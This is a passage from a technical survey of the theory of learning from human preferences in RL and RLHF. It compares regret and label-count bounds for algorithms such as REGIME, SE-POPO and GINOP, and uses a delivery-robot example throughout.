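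Work from 2026 mostly extends the same tools to other settings. *OPRIDE* (2026) selects queries from a stored data set and assumes that the class of return differences has a finite eluder dimension. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) bounds the eluder dimension of a model in which the preference depends on products of one option's features with the other's. This model can represent cyclic preferences, which no reward function can represent, and elliptical potential arguments still apply to it.

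*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares every new trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. The agent can then score policies one at a time and doesn't need PbOP's set of surviving policies. If $M$ labelers judge each pair, the preference term in the regret bound falls by a factor of $\sqrt M$. The transition term doesn't improve, just as it doesn't with larger groups of trajectories.

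### The gap to practice

General classes include useful rewards that a linear model can't represent compactly. Suppose there are 20 switches, and the reward depends on whether the number turned on within some unknown subset is even or odd. Li and colleagues prove that the class of such rewards has an eluder dimension of at most 20, but that a linear model needs at least 1,023 features to represent it, even if the model can pass its output through an increasing function.

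The eluder dimension can be very large even for a neural network with one unit. Li and colleagues consider a single ReLU unit, which computes a weighted sum of $d$ inputs plus a constant and replaces negative results with zero. If the weights and the constant together have length at most $R$, the eluder dimension at accuracy $\epsilon$ is at least $(R/4\epsilon)^{d/2}$. With ten inputs, $R=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this lower bound is almost 10 million, although the unit has only eleven adjustable numbers. The unit can be zero almost everywhere and positive only near one direction, so the learner may have to test many directions separately to find it.

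Regret bounds based on the eluder dimension therefore provide no useful guarantee for ordinary networks. A network may still need fewer than 10 million labels to learn what people want, because the bound counts every setting of the weights, including settings that produce isolated spikes real preferences may never resemble.

Even with a small eluder dimension, the algorithms are hard to run. Computing a width for a network means finding two sets of weights that fit all the past answers but disagree as much as possible about a new pair. This problem isn't convex, and a solver that stops early will underestimate the uncertainty. PbOP also has to compare each policy with every other policy, including those that depend on the whole history of the episode. Chen and colleagues call the algorithm computationally inefficient and leave a faster one to future work.

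Practitioners therefore use approximations:

**Fixed last-layer features.** The designer trains a network, removes its last layer, and uses the outputs of the layer below as $\phi(\tau)$. The design matrix and the linear formulas then apply. The guarantee covers only rewards linear in these features. If the network maps two trajectories to the same features, $x=0$ and the computed uncertainty is zero, even if people strongly prefer one of them. Retraining the network on new answers changes the features, so the designer has to recompute the matrix, and the standard confidence bound no longer applies.

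**Gradient features.** The designer can use the derivatives of the network's output with respect to all its weights as features, instead of the last layer. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Verma and others that gives regret of order $\kappa\tilde d\sqrt T$, where $\tilde d$ is an effective number of features. The analysis applies to very wide networks, whose gradient features barely change during training, so the guarantee does not cover networks of ordinary size.

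The designer can train an ensemble of several networks and use their disagreement in place of the confidence set's width, as Christiano and colleagues did. If all the networks fit the data well enough to belong to the confidence set, their disagreement can't exceed the true width, but it may be far smaller. For example, three networks trained without any answers about flower beds may all predict that flower beds don't affect the reward, and the agent would then have no reason to ask about them. The designer therefore loses the assurance that the true value lies within the measured range.

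Approximate posterior samples make Thompson sampling practical. According to Feng and Fu, earlier work found similar performance with approximate sampling but gave no theoretical guarantee.

### When a linear model is enough

A linear model is a good starting point if the designer can list what people care about and the effects roughly add up. It also works well when labels are few. Adding all squares and products of ten features gives 65 features and keeps the model linear in its weights, but it raises the number of labels needed for a standard error of 0.1 from the 4,000 calculated earlier to 26,000. It is usually better to start by adding only a few products that the designer suspects matter. A general model makes sense only once labels are plentiful or nobody can say what the features should be.

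A query with $x=0$ is a simple check on the model, which predicts an even split. A different result means that a feature is missing. For example, two deliveries might match on all three features while one robot is much louder than the other. If 70 of 100 labelers choose the quieter one, the result is four standard errors from an even split.

Misfit can also show up in comparisons where the features differ. Suppose the owner loses 1.5 points as soon as the robot touches the grass, however long it stays there. A penalty of 0.5 per step fits data from three-step crossings perfectly. For a one-step crossing with everything else equal, the model then predicts that 62% of labelers will prefer to avoid the grass. The true figure is 82%, a difference large enough to detect with a hundred answers.

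An efficient design may never collect those answers. The greedy rule favors large feature differences, so it compares three grass steps with none and skips the one-step crossing that would reveal the problem. More labels from the same design make the estimated weight more precise but don't correct it. The designer should set aside some labels for randomly chosen pairs and check the model's predicted probabilities against them. If the errors are concentrated in one kind of pair, a new feature may fix them. If the majority preferences form a cycle, no reward function will fit them, and the designer needs a preference model like PbOP's.

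Small errors in the assumed preference model can add up over many episodes. Shi and colleagues let the labelers' preference probabilities differ from the model by a total of $\omega$ over $K$ episodes. They prove that the regret of any algorithm can be at least of order $\omega$, and that a standard optimistic algorithm that ignores the deviation can have regret as large as $\omega\sqrt K$, up to the maximum of about $K$. A model that misses part of what people care about produces this kind of systematic deviation. With 10,000 episodes and an average deviation of one percentage point, $\omega$ is 100, which is as large as the $\sqrt K$ from random noise, and the algorithm that ignores the deviation may lose a constant amount in every episode.

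## Comparisons whose answer is nearly certain

Even with the right reward model, a learner can make slow progress because some answers are too predictable. If one trajectory is worth 5 points more than another, a Bradley–Terry labeler prefers it 99.3% of the time. With a gap of 6 points, the labeler prefers it 99.8% of the time. A batch of 100 answers would be unanimous about half the time with a gap of 5 and 78% of the time with a gap of 6, so a unanimous batch barely distinguishes the two gaps. The learner can tell which trajectory is better from the first few answers, but can't tell by how much even from hundreds.

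With $n$ answers about one pair, the variance of the estimated gap is about $1/(ns)$, where $s$ is the slope of the choice curve. The table shows how many answers it takes to reach a standard error of 0.1.

| Reward gap | Chance of preferring the better option | Slope | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 510 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
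| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |

A large gap also makes small differences harder to learn about. Suppose a delivery is worth 6 points instead of 2, and the designer wants to learn the penalty for a step on the grass. Comparing a robot that delivers after one step on the grass with a robot that stays at the depot gives a gap of 5.5. If both robots deliver and only one steps on the grass, the gap is 0.5. The robots in each pair differ by one step on the grass, but an answer about the second pair gives 58 times as much information about the penalty.

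### κ and the label budget

The constant κ describes the worst case. It is the largest value of one over the slope, taken over all gaps that can occur. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (2026) writes the slope at a gap $u$ as $1/(2+e^u+e^{-u})$, which falls as the gap grows in either direction. If the largest possible gap is $r$, then

$$\kappa = 2 + e^{r} + e^{-r}.$$

This is about 5.1 for gaps up to 1, about 150 for gaps up to 5 and about 22,000 for gaps up to 10.

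Zhan and colleagues define κ the same way, for gaps up to $r_{\max}$, but their printed formula has $e^{2r_{\max}}$ in place of $e^{r_{\max}}$. For $r_{\max}=5$, that would give 22,000 instead of 150. The doubled exponent is right when rewards run from $-r_{\max}$ to $r_{\max}$, because two options can then differ by $2r_{\max}$. Papers use both conventions, so comparing their values of κ requires checking which reward range each paper assumes.

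REGIME's label count grows with $\kappa^2d^2/\epsilon^2$. Ignoring other factors, with ten features and an allowed error of 0.1, the count is about 260,000 labels for gaps up to 1, 226 million for gaps up to 5 and 4.9 trillion for gaps up to 10. One very bad trajectory that the agent could produce is enough to raise κ for the whole problem, even if no comparison ever includes it.

This exponential growth arises partly because the proofs are too pessimistic, partly because the algorithms query the wrong pairs, and partly because the problem does require some of those answers.

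### Pessimistic proofs

The proof of REGIME's bound assumes every answer is as noisy as a coin flip, then multiplies the error by κ to allow for the flat part of the curve. But an answer that goes the same way 99.3% of the time has little noise. Its variance is $p(1-p)$, which equals the curve's slope, so the noise shrinks where the curve flattens. A proof that takes this into account has $\sqrt\kappa$ in the confidence radius instead of κ. The label count depends on the square of the radius, so it grows with κ instead of κ².

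Under the cruder argument, a single pair with a gap of 5 would need about 570,000 answers to reach a standard error of 0.1, compared with 15,000 in the table.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues get the smaller radius from a likelihood-ratio confidence set. Their algorithm, RPO, needs on the order of $\kappa d^3/\epsilon^2$ labels. With ten features, this is less than REGIME's bound once $\kappa$ exceeds 10, which happens at a gap of just over 2. They note that weighting the design matrix by the slopes would remove $\sqrt\kappa$ from the radius, but that the factor would then reappear in the regret bound.

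Researchers had already gone further for logistic bandits, in which the learner picks one option and gets a yes-or-no answer with logistic probability. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) lowers the regret from about $\kappa d\sqrt T$ to $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$. A second algorithm lowers it to about $d\sqrt T + \kappa d^2$, up to logarithmic factors, so κ no longer multiplies the term that grows with $\sqrt T$. This required a different algorithm as well as a better proof.

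### Opponents that always lose

An error in a predicted reward gap is roughly the error in the preference probability divided by the slope at that pair, so it depends on which pairs the algorithm asks about. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that several methods for language models compare a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, the model that training starts from. As the current policy improves, it wins nearly every comparison, and the answers stop showing how to improve it.

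Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that this can fail for a very long time. Their example has three actions, with rewards of 0, $r_{\max}-2$ and $r_{\max}$, and a reference policy that almost always picks the worst one. Both good actions beat the worst one nearly every time, so the learner can't tell which of them is better. If the reference policy picks the good actions rarely enough, then with probability at least 1/64 the learner stays at least 0.01 short of the best achievable objective for up to $e^{r_{\max}}/2$ rounds, or about 11,000 rounds when $r_{\max}=10$. The majority result of eleven direct comparisons between the two good actions would identify the better one more than 99.9% of the time.

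Taking both responses from the current policy doesn't always help. In Li and Yan's other example, one action has a reward of 1 and two have a reward of 0, so no comparison has a nearly certain answer. The algorithm they analyze, VPO, adds a bonus for actions that might be much better than a fixed baseline. If the baseline is the best action and the learner hasn't tried it yet, the bonus favors the other two. VPO then compares those two with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the baseline.

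The exponential comes from how these methods turn rewards into a policy. They subtract a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the reference policy. The resulting policy picks an action with probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$, so it almost never picks an action that looks $r_{\max}$ worse than the others. With $r_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, VPO has at least a 16% chance of missing the best action for 11,000 rounds.

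### Choosing better opponents

SE-POPO, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, replaces the opponent at intervals. Within an interval, it measures progress by preference regret, which is the best policy's win rate against the opponent minus the current policy's:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \big[\Pr(y^*\succ y') - \Pr(y_t\succ y')\big].$$

Here $y^*$ comes from the best policy, $y_t$ from the current policy and $y'$ from the opponent. The exploration bonus favors rewards under which some policy would have a high win rate against this opponent. Up to its dependence on the number of candidate rewards, the preference regret is of order $\sqrt{dT}$, with no exponential factor.

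A small loss in win rate can still accompany a large loss in reward if the opponent is weak. But if the reward of $y_t$ is at most one point higher than that of $y'$, win rate still changes quickly with reward at that pair. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss in reward is then at most $20R_{\max}$ times the loss in win rate, where $R_{\max}$ is the reward range.

SE-POPO reaches such an opponent in stages. Suppose the best response is 10 points better than the opponent's and wins almost every time. A policy within 10 percentage points of that win rate wins about 90% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 2.2 points. This policy becomes the next opponent, and about five stages close the gap. For about $R_{\max}$ stages, the theorem gives a label count of order $dR_{\max}^7\log|\mathcal R|/\epsilon^2$, where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate rewards.

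This settled an open question, since earlier researchers had suspected that the exponential might be unavoidable. But $R^7$ still exceeds $e^R$ until the range reaches about 21.5, and $e^{2R}$ until it reaches about 6.6. Besides the Bradley–Terry model, the main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features.

Li and Yan update the opponent in every round:

1. Draw one response from the previous policy and one from the current policy, and ask which is better.
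2. Find the reward that best combines a good fit to all the answers with a large possible improvement over the current policy.
3. Make the next policy the best one for that reward, including the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

The bonus in step 2 favors responses whose advantage over the current policy is uncertain. The next query compares the new policy with the current one, so it reduces that uncertainty.

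For a finite set of $A$ actions, the regret grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ and polynomially in the other parameters, provided the reference policy does not strongly favor actions that people clearly dislike. The exponent is 2/3 for $\beta=1$ and 0.505 for $\beta=0.02$, which is close to the usual 1/2. Li and Yan conjecture that any method without the exponential factor must have a slower rate of this kind.

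The dependence on $A$ is a bigger obstacle. When $\beta=0$, the bound includes the term $A^2r_{\max}\sqrt T$, but no policy can lose more than $r_{\max}T$. With 1,000 actions, the bound is therefore uninformative for about the first trillion rounds. The analysis also leaves out prompts, so it doesn't cover a language model that answers different questions.

Chen and colleagues tested how the choice of opponent affects the training of a language model, using a reward model in place of human labelers. After three rounds with both responses drawn from the latest policy, the model beat the starting model 91.2% of the time. It did so 89.4% of the time when one response was drawn from the starting model instead. The average rewards differed more, at about −0.02 for the first setup and −2.63 for the second. Their table swaps these two rewards, but the text and the main results support the order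 given here.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEPO, an algorithm that addresses a different weakness, which is that past comparisons can leave some directions in feature space poorly covered. DEPO computes features from a frozen language model's last layer, keeps a design matrix of past comparisons, and gives a larger bonus to pairs that point in poorly covered directions. In the paper's tests, the comparisons DEPO collected covered more directions than those of three other methods.

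DEPO's bound still contains a factor exponential in the reward scale. The main theorem adds a condition that the feature differences vary by at least $\gamma$ in every direction, which changes the exploration term from $d\sqrt T$ to $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$. The new term is no smaller than the old one, although Zhang and colleagues present it as an improvement. They also assume that feature differences have length at most one, so $\gamma$ is at most $1/d$ and $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ is at least $d\sqrt T$. The case for DEPO therefore depends on its experiments.

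### GINOP

GINOP, the algorithm of Ben Yahmed and colleagues (September 2026), combines a better choice of pairs with a tighter proof. It covers bandits with a general class of reward functions. In each round it does the following:

1. **Fit the reward.** Find the function $\hat f$ with the smallest log loss on the past answers. This is the maximum-likelihood fit.
2. **Build a confidence set.** Keep every function whose total log loss is within a fixed margin of the best.
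3. **Compute the widths.** For each pair, let $\omega(x,x')$ be the largest disagreement in the set about the reward gap between $x$ and $x'$.
4. **Choose both options together.** Select the pair that maximizes $\hat f(x)+\hat f(x')+\omega(x,x')$.
5. **Ask for one label** and add it to the data.

Log loss suits this problem better than squared error because it accounts for the low noise in nearly certain answers. Suppose one function predicts 99.9% when the truth is 99%, and another predicts 50.9% when the truth is 50%. Their squared errors are the same, but the first function's expected excess log loss is about 87 times as large. A few unlikely answers are enough to rule it out, while the second function could remain plausible after thousands of answers.

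The rule in step 4 favors pairs in which both options look good. Suppose the estimated rewards of options A, B and C are 2, 1.8 and −3, and the width is 0.6 for A and B and 4 for A and C. The score is then 4.4 for A and B, 3 for A and C, and 4 for A paired with itself, which has zero width. GINOP therefore selects A and B, while an algorithm that used only widths would select A and C. GINOP would also select A and C if their width were above 5.4, because C could then plausibly be the best option.

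Many earlier methods choose one option first and then find an opponent for it. Choosing both together leads to a short proof that the average loss of the pair is never more than its width. Let $x^*$ be the best option and $f^*$ the true reward. GINOP preferred $(x,x')$ to $(x^*,x)$, so

$$\hat f(x')+\omega(x,x') \ge \hat f(x^*)+\omega(x^*,x).$$

If $f^*$ is in the confidence set, $\omega(x^*,x)$ is at least the true gap between $x^*$ and $x$ minus the estimated gap. Substituting this gives

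$$f^*(x^*)-f^*(x) \le \omega(x,x')+\hat f(x')-\hat f(x).$$

The same inequality holds with $x$ and $x'$ swapped. Adding the two inequalities cancels the estimates and leaves twice the width on the right, so the average loss is at most $\omega(x,x')$.

If both options are close to the best, they are also close to each other, and the slope is near 1/4. Lopsided comparisons can occur only in rounds with a large loss, and those rounds must have large widths. Ben Yahmed and colleagues show that the sum of the squared widths contains κ but grows only logarithmically with $T$.

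To count surprises without bringing κ back, they define a locally sensitive eluder dimension. Instead of comparing any two functions in the class, as the standard version does, it compares each function $q$ with the true one, $q^*$, which here give reward gaps. A pair $z$ is independent of the earlier pairs if some $q$ has a total expected excess log loss of at most $\varepsilon^2$ on them and also satisfies

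$$\sigma'\big(q^*(z)\big)\,\big(q^*(z)-q(z)\big)^2 > \varepsilon^2.$$

Weighting errors by the slope makes them count less on pairs whose answer is nearly certain. An error of 3 points counts as 2.25 when the true gap is 0, but only as 0.0004 when the gap is 10. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of surprises measured this way, and for a linear reward it is about $d$, whatever κ is. The dimension appears only in the proof, so the algorithm doesn't have to compute it.

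With $d_\sigma$ for this dimension and $\mathcal N$ for the covering number, the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{T\,d_\sigma\log\mathcal N} + \kappa\,d_\sigma^2\log\mathcal N,$$

up to logarithmic factors. For a linear reward this is $d\sqrt T+\kappa d^3$. The first term matches a known lower bound, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences can be as efficient as learning from observed rewards.

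That conclusion holds only in the long run. With ten features and gaps up to 5, the term with κ remains larger for more than 200 million rounds. But bounds like this can be very pessimistic. In simulations with 30 options and only 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than every other method tested except MR-LPF, which did about as well and also avoids the dependence on κ. Computing the widths is still difficult for general function classes.

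In *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result with an algorithm that picks the option with the highest estimated reward and then an optimistic opponent. They explain that the opponent has to be good even if only the first option matters to the user, because a poor opponent makes the answer predictable, however good the first option is. For linear rewards between $-B$ and $B$, their regret bound is $d\sqrt{BT}+\kappa^2d^2B^2$. With ten features and reward gaps up to 10, the second term is about 1.2 trillion, compared with 22 million for GINOP.

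The next table compares the label counts for ten features and an error of 0.1. It leaves out constants, logarithms and other parameters, and takes $\log|\mathcal R|$ to be about $d$.

| Method | Order of the label count | Gaps up to 5 | Gaps up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REGIME | $\kappa^2d^2/\epsilon^2$ | 226 million | 4.9 trillion |
| RPO | $\kappa d^3/\epsilon^2$ | 15 million | 2.2 billion |
| SE-POPO | $d^2r^7/\epsilon^2$ | 780 million | 100 billion |
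| GINOP | $d^2/\epsilon^2+\kappa d^3/\epsilon$ | 1.5 million | 220 million |

The settings differ, so this is only a rough guide. REGIME and RPO handle problems with many steps, SE-POPO chooses one response to each prompt, and GINOP's figure measures the average loss during learning in a bandit.

### What the problem itself requires

In a bandit, the learner only has to find the best option, and it can do so by comparing good options with each other. GINOP's bound shows that the exponential factor then doesn't have to multiply the main term. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) has a similar result for the final choice in a logistic bandit. It shows that the loss must be at least of order $d/\sqrt{\kappa_*T}$, where $\kappa_*$ depends on the slope at the best option, and it gives algorithms whose bounds avoid the worst-case κ in the main term.

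The number of answers needed to measure a gap directly grows exponentially with the size of the gap. A gap of 10 takes 2.2 million answers, but the total falls to about 24,000 if the designer can find four intermediate trajectories that split the gap into five steps of 2 points, then measure each step and add them up.

When an environment involves chance, an agent may need to know the size of a large gap between two trajectories when no other trajectory falls between them. Suppose a shortcut leads to an accident on one trip in ten, and the safe route scores 1.5 points lower than an accident-free shortcut. If an accident lowers the shortcut's score by 10 points, the shortcut loses 1 point on average and is better than the safe route. If an accident lowers it by 20 points, the shortcut loses 2 on average and the safe route is better. A labeler who compares an accident with the safe route will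 prefer the accident about once in 5,000 answers in the first case, and almost never in the second. Choosing a different pair from these three trajectories doesn't help, because every comparison that involves an accident is lopsided. GINOP's guarantee doesn't apply here, since the agent chooses a policy and not a single outcome.

Random errors by labelers make large gaps even harder to measure. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed in their experiments, at least 5% are wrong however large the gap is. A model fitted without correcting for this would estimate a gap of 10 or 20 as about 2.9. Asking thousands of people about the accident would then mostly measure their error rate. It would be easier to ask how large a risk of an accident they would accept to avoid the longer route, but that question can't be posed as a comparison of two trajectories.

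### Keeping comparisons informative

The simplest precaution is to compare options of similar quality. The designer can draw both options from recent policies instead of pairing the newest policy with the original one. The options should still differ in their features. Once there are enough answers to estimate the reward reliably, the designer can multiply each pair's squared norm by its estimated slope and choose the pairs with the largest product.

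Shorter segments also help when rewards build up over time. If two trajectories can differ by up to half a point at each of 20 steps, the largest gap is 10 and κ is about 22,000. With four-step clips, the largest gap is 2 and κ is 9.5. But a clip can cut off the consequences of an action, such as the delivery that makes squeezing past a person worthwhile. Action queries avoid this by asking labelers to take later rewards into account. For these queries, κ depends on the range of the optimal advantage.

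The designer should watch for batches in which the favored option almost always wins. If the model predicts the better option with probability $p$, an answer carries $4p(1-p)$ times as much information about the gap between the options as an answer to an even comparison. A thousand answers with $p=0.99$ are therefore worth about 40 even ones. If labelers agree with the model 99% of the time, the remaining budget is better spent on more evenly matched options or shorter clips. If they agree only 90% of the time, the model is overconfident, and the answers it got wrong are worth examining before changing the queries.

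## Asking about single actions instead of whole trajectories

Two trajectories can end up far apart in total reward because many small differences add up. An action query isolates one of those differences by asking which of two actions is better in a state $s$ at step $h$. Zhan and colleagues model the answer as

$$\Pr(a^1 \succ a^0 \mid s,h) = \sigma\big(A^*_h(s,a^1) - A^*_h(s,a^0)\big), \qquad A^*_h(s,a) = Q^*_h(s,a) - V^*_h(s).$$

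Here $Q^*_h(s,a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards, and $V^*_h(s)$ is the expected reward from acting optimally throughout. The optimal advantage, $Q^*_h(s,a) - V^*_h(s)$, is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. Since $V^*_h(s)$ is the same for both actions, it cancels, and the labeler in effect compares their $Q^*$ values.

In a deterministic environment, a trajectory's total reward equals the value of its starting state plus the sum of its optimal advantages. A gap of 10 points between two trajectories with the same start may therefore come from twenty decisions that each lower the total by half a point. Comparing the whole trajectories would then have a nearly certain answer, even though each of the twenty decisions is a close comparison.

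### Three ways to judge an action

Instead of judging by the optimal advantage, labelers might count only the immediate reward or imagine themselves taking over after the action. The table shows how the delivery robot's choices look under each standard. The labeler in the last column would always wait at an occupied bench. In the second row, the bench is occupied 80% of the time instead of 50%.

| Choice | Immediate reward only | Optimal behavior afterwards | The labeler's own behavior afterwards |
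|---|---|---|---|
| At the occupied bench: squeeze past or wait | Wait (0 against −1) | Squeeze past (1 against 0) | Squeeze past (1 against 0) |
| At the depot: path or lawn | Path (0 against −0.5) | Path (1.2 against 0.5) | Lawn (0.5 against 0.4) |

A labeler who always waits would still prefer squeezing past, because they are comparing where each action leads, and once the robot is past the bench, even they would go on to deliver the parcel. At the depot, the same habit makes them expect to get stuck at the bench four times out of five, so the path is worth only 0.4 to them.

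Judging actions by immediate reward can still work if the agent plans ahead. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) define preferences between any two state–action pairs, even pairs from different states. Preferences based on differences in reward are a special case, and preferences can also be cyclic. The agent looks for a policy whose long-run mix of states and actions is, on average, at least as good as that of any other policy. Under a standard condition on the transitions, this policy can be computed exactly in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. Their theory assumes the preferences are known, so it doesn't cover how many labels an agent needs to learn them.

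### REGIME-action

Zhan and colleagues adapt their method for trajectories to action queries. They assume that the optimal advantage at each step is linear in known features, $A^*_h(s,a) = \langle \phi_h(s,a), \xi^*_h\rangle$, with a separate weight vector $\xi^*_h$ for every step. The agent then does the following:

1. **Start a design matrix for each step**, $M_h = \lambda I$.
2. **Choose the least covered pair of policies.** For step $h$, find the policies $\pi^0$ and $\pi^1$ that maximize
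$$\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\pi^0}\big[\phi_h(s_h,\pi^0) - \phi_h(s_h,\pi^1)\big]\Big\|_{M_h^{-1}},$$
where $\phi_h(s,\pi)$ is the average feature vector of the action that $\pi$ takes in $s$.
3. **Update the matrix** with the outer product of the selected difference. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $N$ pairs of policies for every step $h$.
4. **Reach the states.** For each pair, run $\pi^0$ until step $h$. In the state it reaches, draw one action from each policy.
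5. **Ask for labels.** Send all the states, each with its two actions, to the labelers.
6. **Fit the advantages** with a separate logistic regression for each step.
7. **Act greedily.** In every state, take the action with the highest fitted advantage.

The agent follows $\pi^0$ to the state at step $h$, where the query compares an action from $\pi^0$ with one from $\pi^1$. Each query therefore takes one rollout, which can stop at step $h$ without the agent carrying out either action. The trajectory method runs two complete rollouts per query. It also has to plan with the fitted reward at the end, whereas the fitted advantages already account for what happens later.

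To ask about the bench, for example, a designer could have $\pi^0$ take the path and squeeze past people, and $\pi^1$ wait for them to move. On half the trips the bench is empty and both policies propose walking on, so the feature difference is zero and the answer carries no information. The algorithm as written still sends these queries to the labelers, but the designer can drop them without affecting the fit.

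Step 2 requires knowing which states each policy reaches. Zhan and colleagues assume known transitions for brevity, but note that an agent that doesn't know them can first explore with a reward-free oracle, as in the trajectory version.

### Counting the labels

Let $B_{\text{adv}}$ be the size of the largest optimal advantage, and let $\kappa_{\text{adv}}$ be the value of κ for gaps up to $B_{\text{adv}}$. As before, $R$ and $B$ bound the lengths of the feature and weight vectors. Theorem 3 states that the greedy policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best one, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

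$$\lambda \ge 4R^2, \qquad N \ge \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\lambda\,\kappa_{\text{adv}}^2B^2R^2H^2d^2\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

This $N$ is the number of labels for one step of the episode. The total label count is $HN$, which with the smallest allowed $\lambda$ is of order

$$\frac{\kappa_{\text{adv}}^2B^2R^4H^3d^2\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

A policy's suboptimality is the sum, over the $H$ steps, of the average advantage it loses in the states it visits. Keeping the total below $\epsilon$ therefore limits the loss to $\epsilon/H$ per step. The number of labels grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so this limit accounts for two of the three factors of $H$. The third comes from fitting $H$ separate weight vectors.

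Within a step, the proof follows the one for trajectories, except that the relevant comparison is between the returned policy's action and the optimal action in the states the returned policy reaches.

Suppose an episode has 20 steps, total rewards differ by up to 10, and no advantage is larger than 1. Then κ is about 22,000 and $\kappa_{\text{adv}}$ is about 5.1. The squared factor falls from about $4.9\times10^8$ to about 26, a reduction of 19 million. (The appendix prints $\kappa_{\text{adv}}$ with the same doubled exponent as κ, but two advantages between −1 and 0 differ by at most 1.)

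Read literally, the theorems charge nothing for this reduction, since the trajectory bound contains $H^5$ and the action bound $H^3$. But part of that $H^5$ comes from a loose last step in the proof. If both proofs keep their error terms as sums, the terms that involve the choice curve are

$$\frac{\kappa^2H^2d^2}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{ for trajectories}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\kappa_{\text{adv}}^2H^3d^2}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{ for actions.}$$

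The $H$ separate estimation problems therefore introduce an extra factor of 20 here, which is far smaller than 19 million. But when trajectories have similar total rewards, comparing whole trajectories gives the smaller term. With 20 steps and advantages of up to 1, this happens if the total rewards never differ by more than about 3.

In practice, the advantage is also much smaller than a factor of 19 million. A proof that accounts for the low noise in answers to lopsided comparisons replaces κ² with κ, which reduces the ratio to about 4,300. A designer can also avoid many lopsided comparisons by pairing trajectories of similar quality.

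### When mistakes can be repaired

An advantage is small if the agent can recover from the action. Suppose a robot takes 20 steps and earns half a point for each step that ends on a path, so its total reward can range up to 10. If it steps off the path, it can return on the next step and loses half a point. If it's already off the path and moves further away, it delays its return by two steps and loses one point. The robot can't lose more than one point from any single action, however early it comes, so this task has the numbers used above.

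The delivery robot's task is different because, with one step left at the front door, failing to hand over the parcel loses the full 2 points. The same is true of any task with one big reward and a deadline. Giving the robot more time reduces the loss from early mistakes, but a delay at the last moment still loses the whole reward. $B_{\text{adv}}$ is a maximum over all states and actions, so the loss at that moment determines it. Switching to action queries therefore does little to improve the guarantee for the delivery robot.

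In practice, nobody needs to ask whether a robot at the door should hand over the parcel, so only the size of the advantages for decisions that are in doubt matters. If these advantages are moderate, action queries can work well even though the theorem's constant is bad. They don't help if the decisions in doubt are irreversible, such as whether to drive through deep water. A labeler who thinks the robot would be destroyed will say no every time, and the answers won't show how bad losing it would be.

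### Learning from an imperfect expert

Few labelers know the optimal policy. Sekhari and colleagues assume only that an expert compares actions by $Q^{\pi_e}$, the reward the expert would expect to earn by taking over after the action. This setting matches that of Zhan and colleagues only if the expert's own policy is optimal, although Sekhari and colleagues describe the two as the same. As the choice at the depot showed, a less capable expert can give different answers.

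The AURORAE algorithm treats each step of the episode as a separate bandit problem, with its own copy of a bandit algorithm called AURORA. At each step, the learner passes the current state to that step's copy, which returns two actions and requests a comparison between them only if more than one action could still be the best. The learner updates its estimates if it receives an answer, then takes one of the two actions at random.

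Regret here is the expert's value minus the learner's, added up over $T$ episodes. With $m$ actions, it is at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(H\min\Big\{\sqrt{mT\beta},\ \frac{m^2\beta^2\dim_E}{\Delta}\Big\}\right) - \mathrm{Adv}_T, \qquad \mathrm{Adv}_T = \sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\pi_t}\Big[\max_a A_h^{\pi_e}(s_h,a)\Big].$$

The radius of the confidence set is $\beta$, which grows only logarithmically with $T$ for the logistic curve, and $\dim_E$ is the eluder dimension. The gap $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in $Q^{\pi_e}$ between the best and second-best actions across all states. The advantage $A^{\pi_e}_h(s,a) = Q^{\pi_e}_h(s,a) - V^{\pi_e}_h(s)$ compares an action with the expert's own policy, so it is positive whenever the expert can see that the action would lead to a better result than what they would normally do.

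The learner can therefore beat the expert. Suppose the expert always takes the path and waits if the bench is occupied. With the bench occupied half the time, this policy has a value of 1. When the robot asks about the occupied bench, the expert usually says that squeezing past is better. A robot that learns to squeeze past earns 1.5 per trip, half a point more than the expert. Over $T$ trips, $\mathrm{Adv}_T$ grows like $0.5T$ and the loss from learning grows only like $\sqrt T$, so the regret eventually becomes negative.

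An expert demonstrating the task would have waited. DAgger, a standard imitation method, asks the expert which action to take but doesn't guarantee that the learner will outperform the expert. Sekhari and colleagues point out that earlier methods that could outperform the expert needed both the expert's actions and the rewards.

The improvement covers only one decision, though. With the bench occupied 80% of the time, the expert's policy is worth 0.4. The expert now tells the robot to take the lawn, which is worth 0.5, so the robot does better than the expert. But the best policy, taking the path and squeezing past, is worth 1.2. The expert never recommends the path, because they picture themselves waiting at the end of it. To improve the robot further, the expert would have to judge the actions again, this time imagining that the improved robot takes over after each one.

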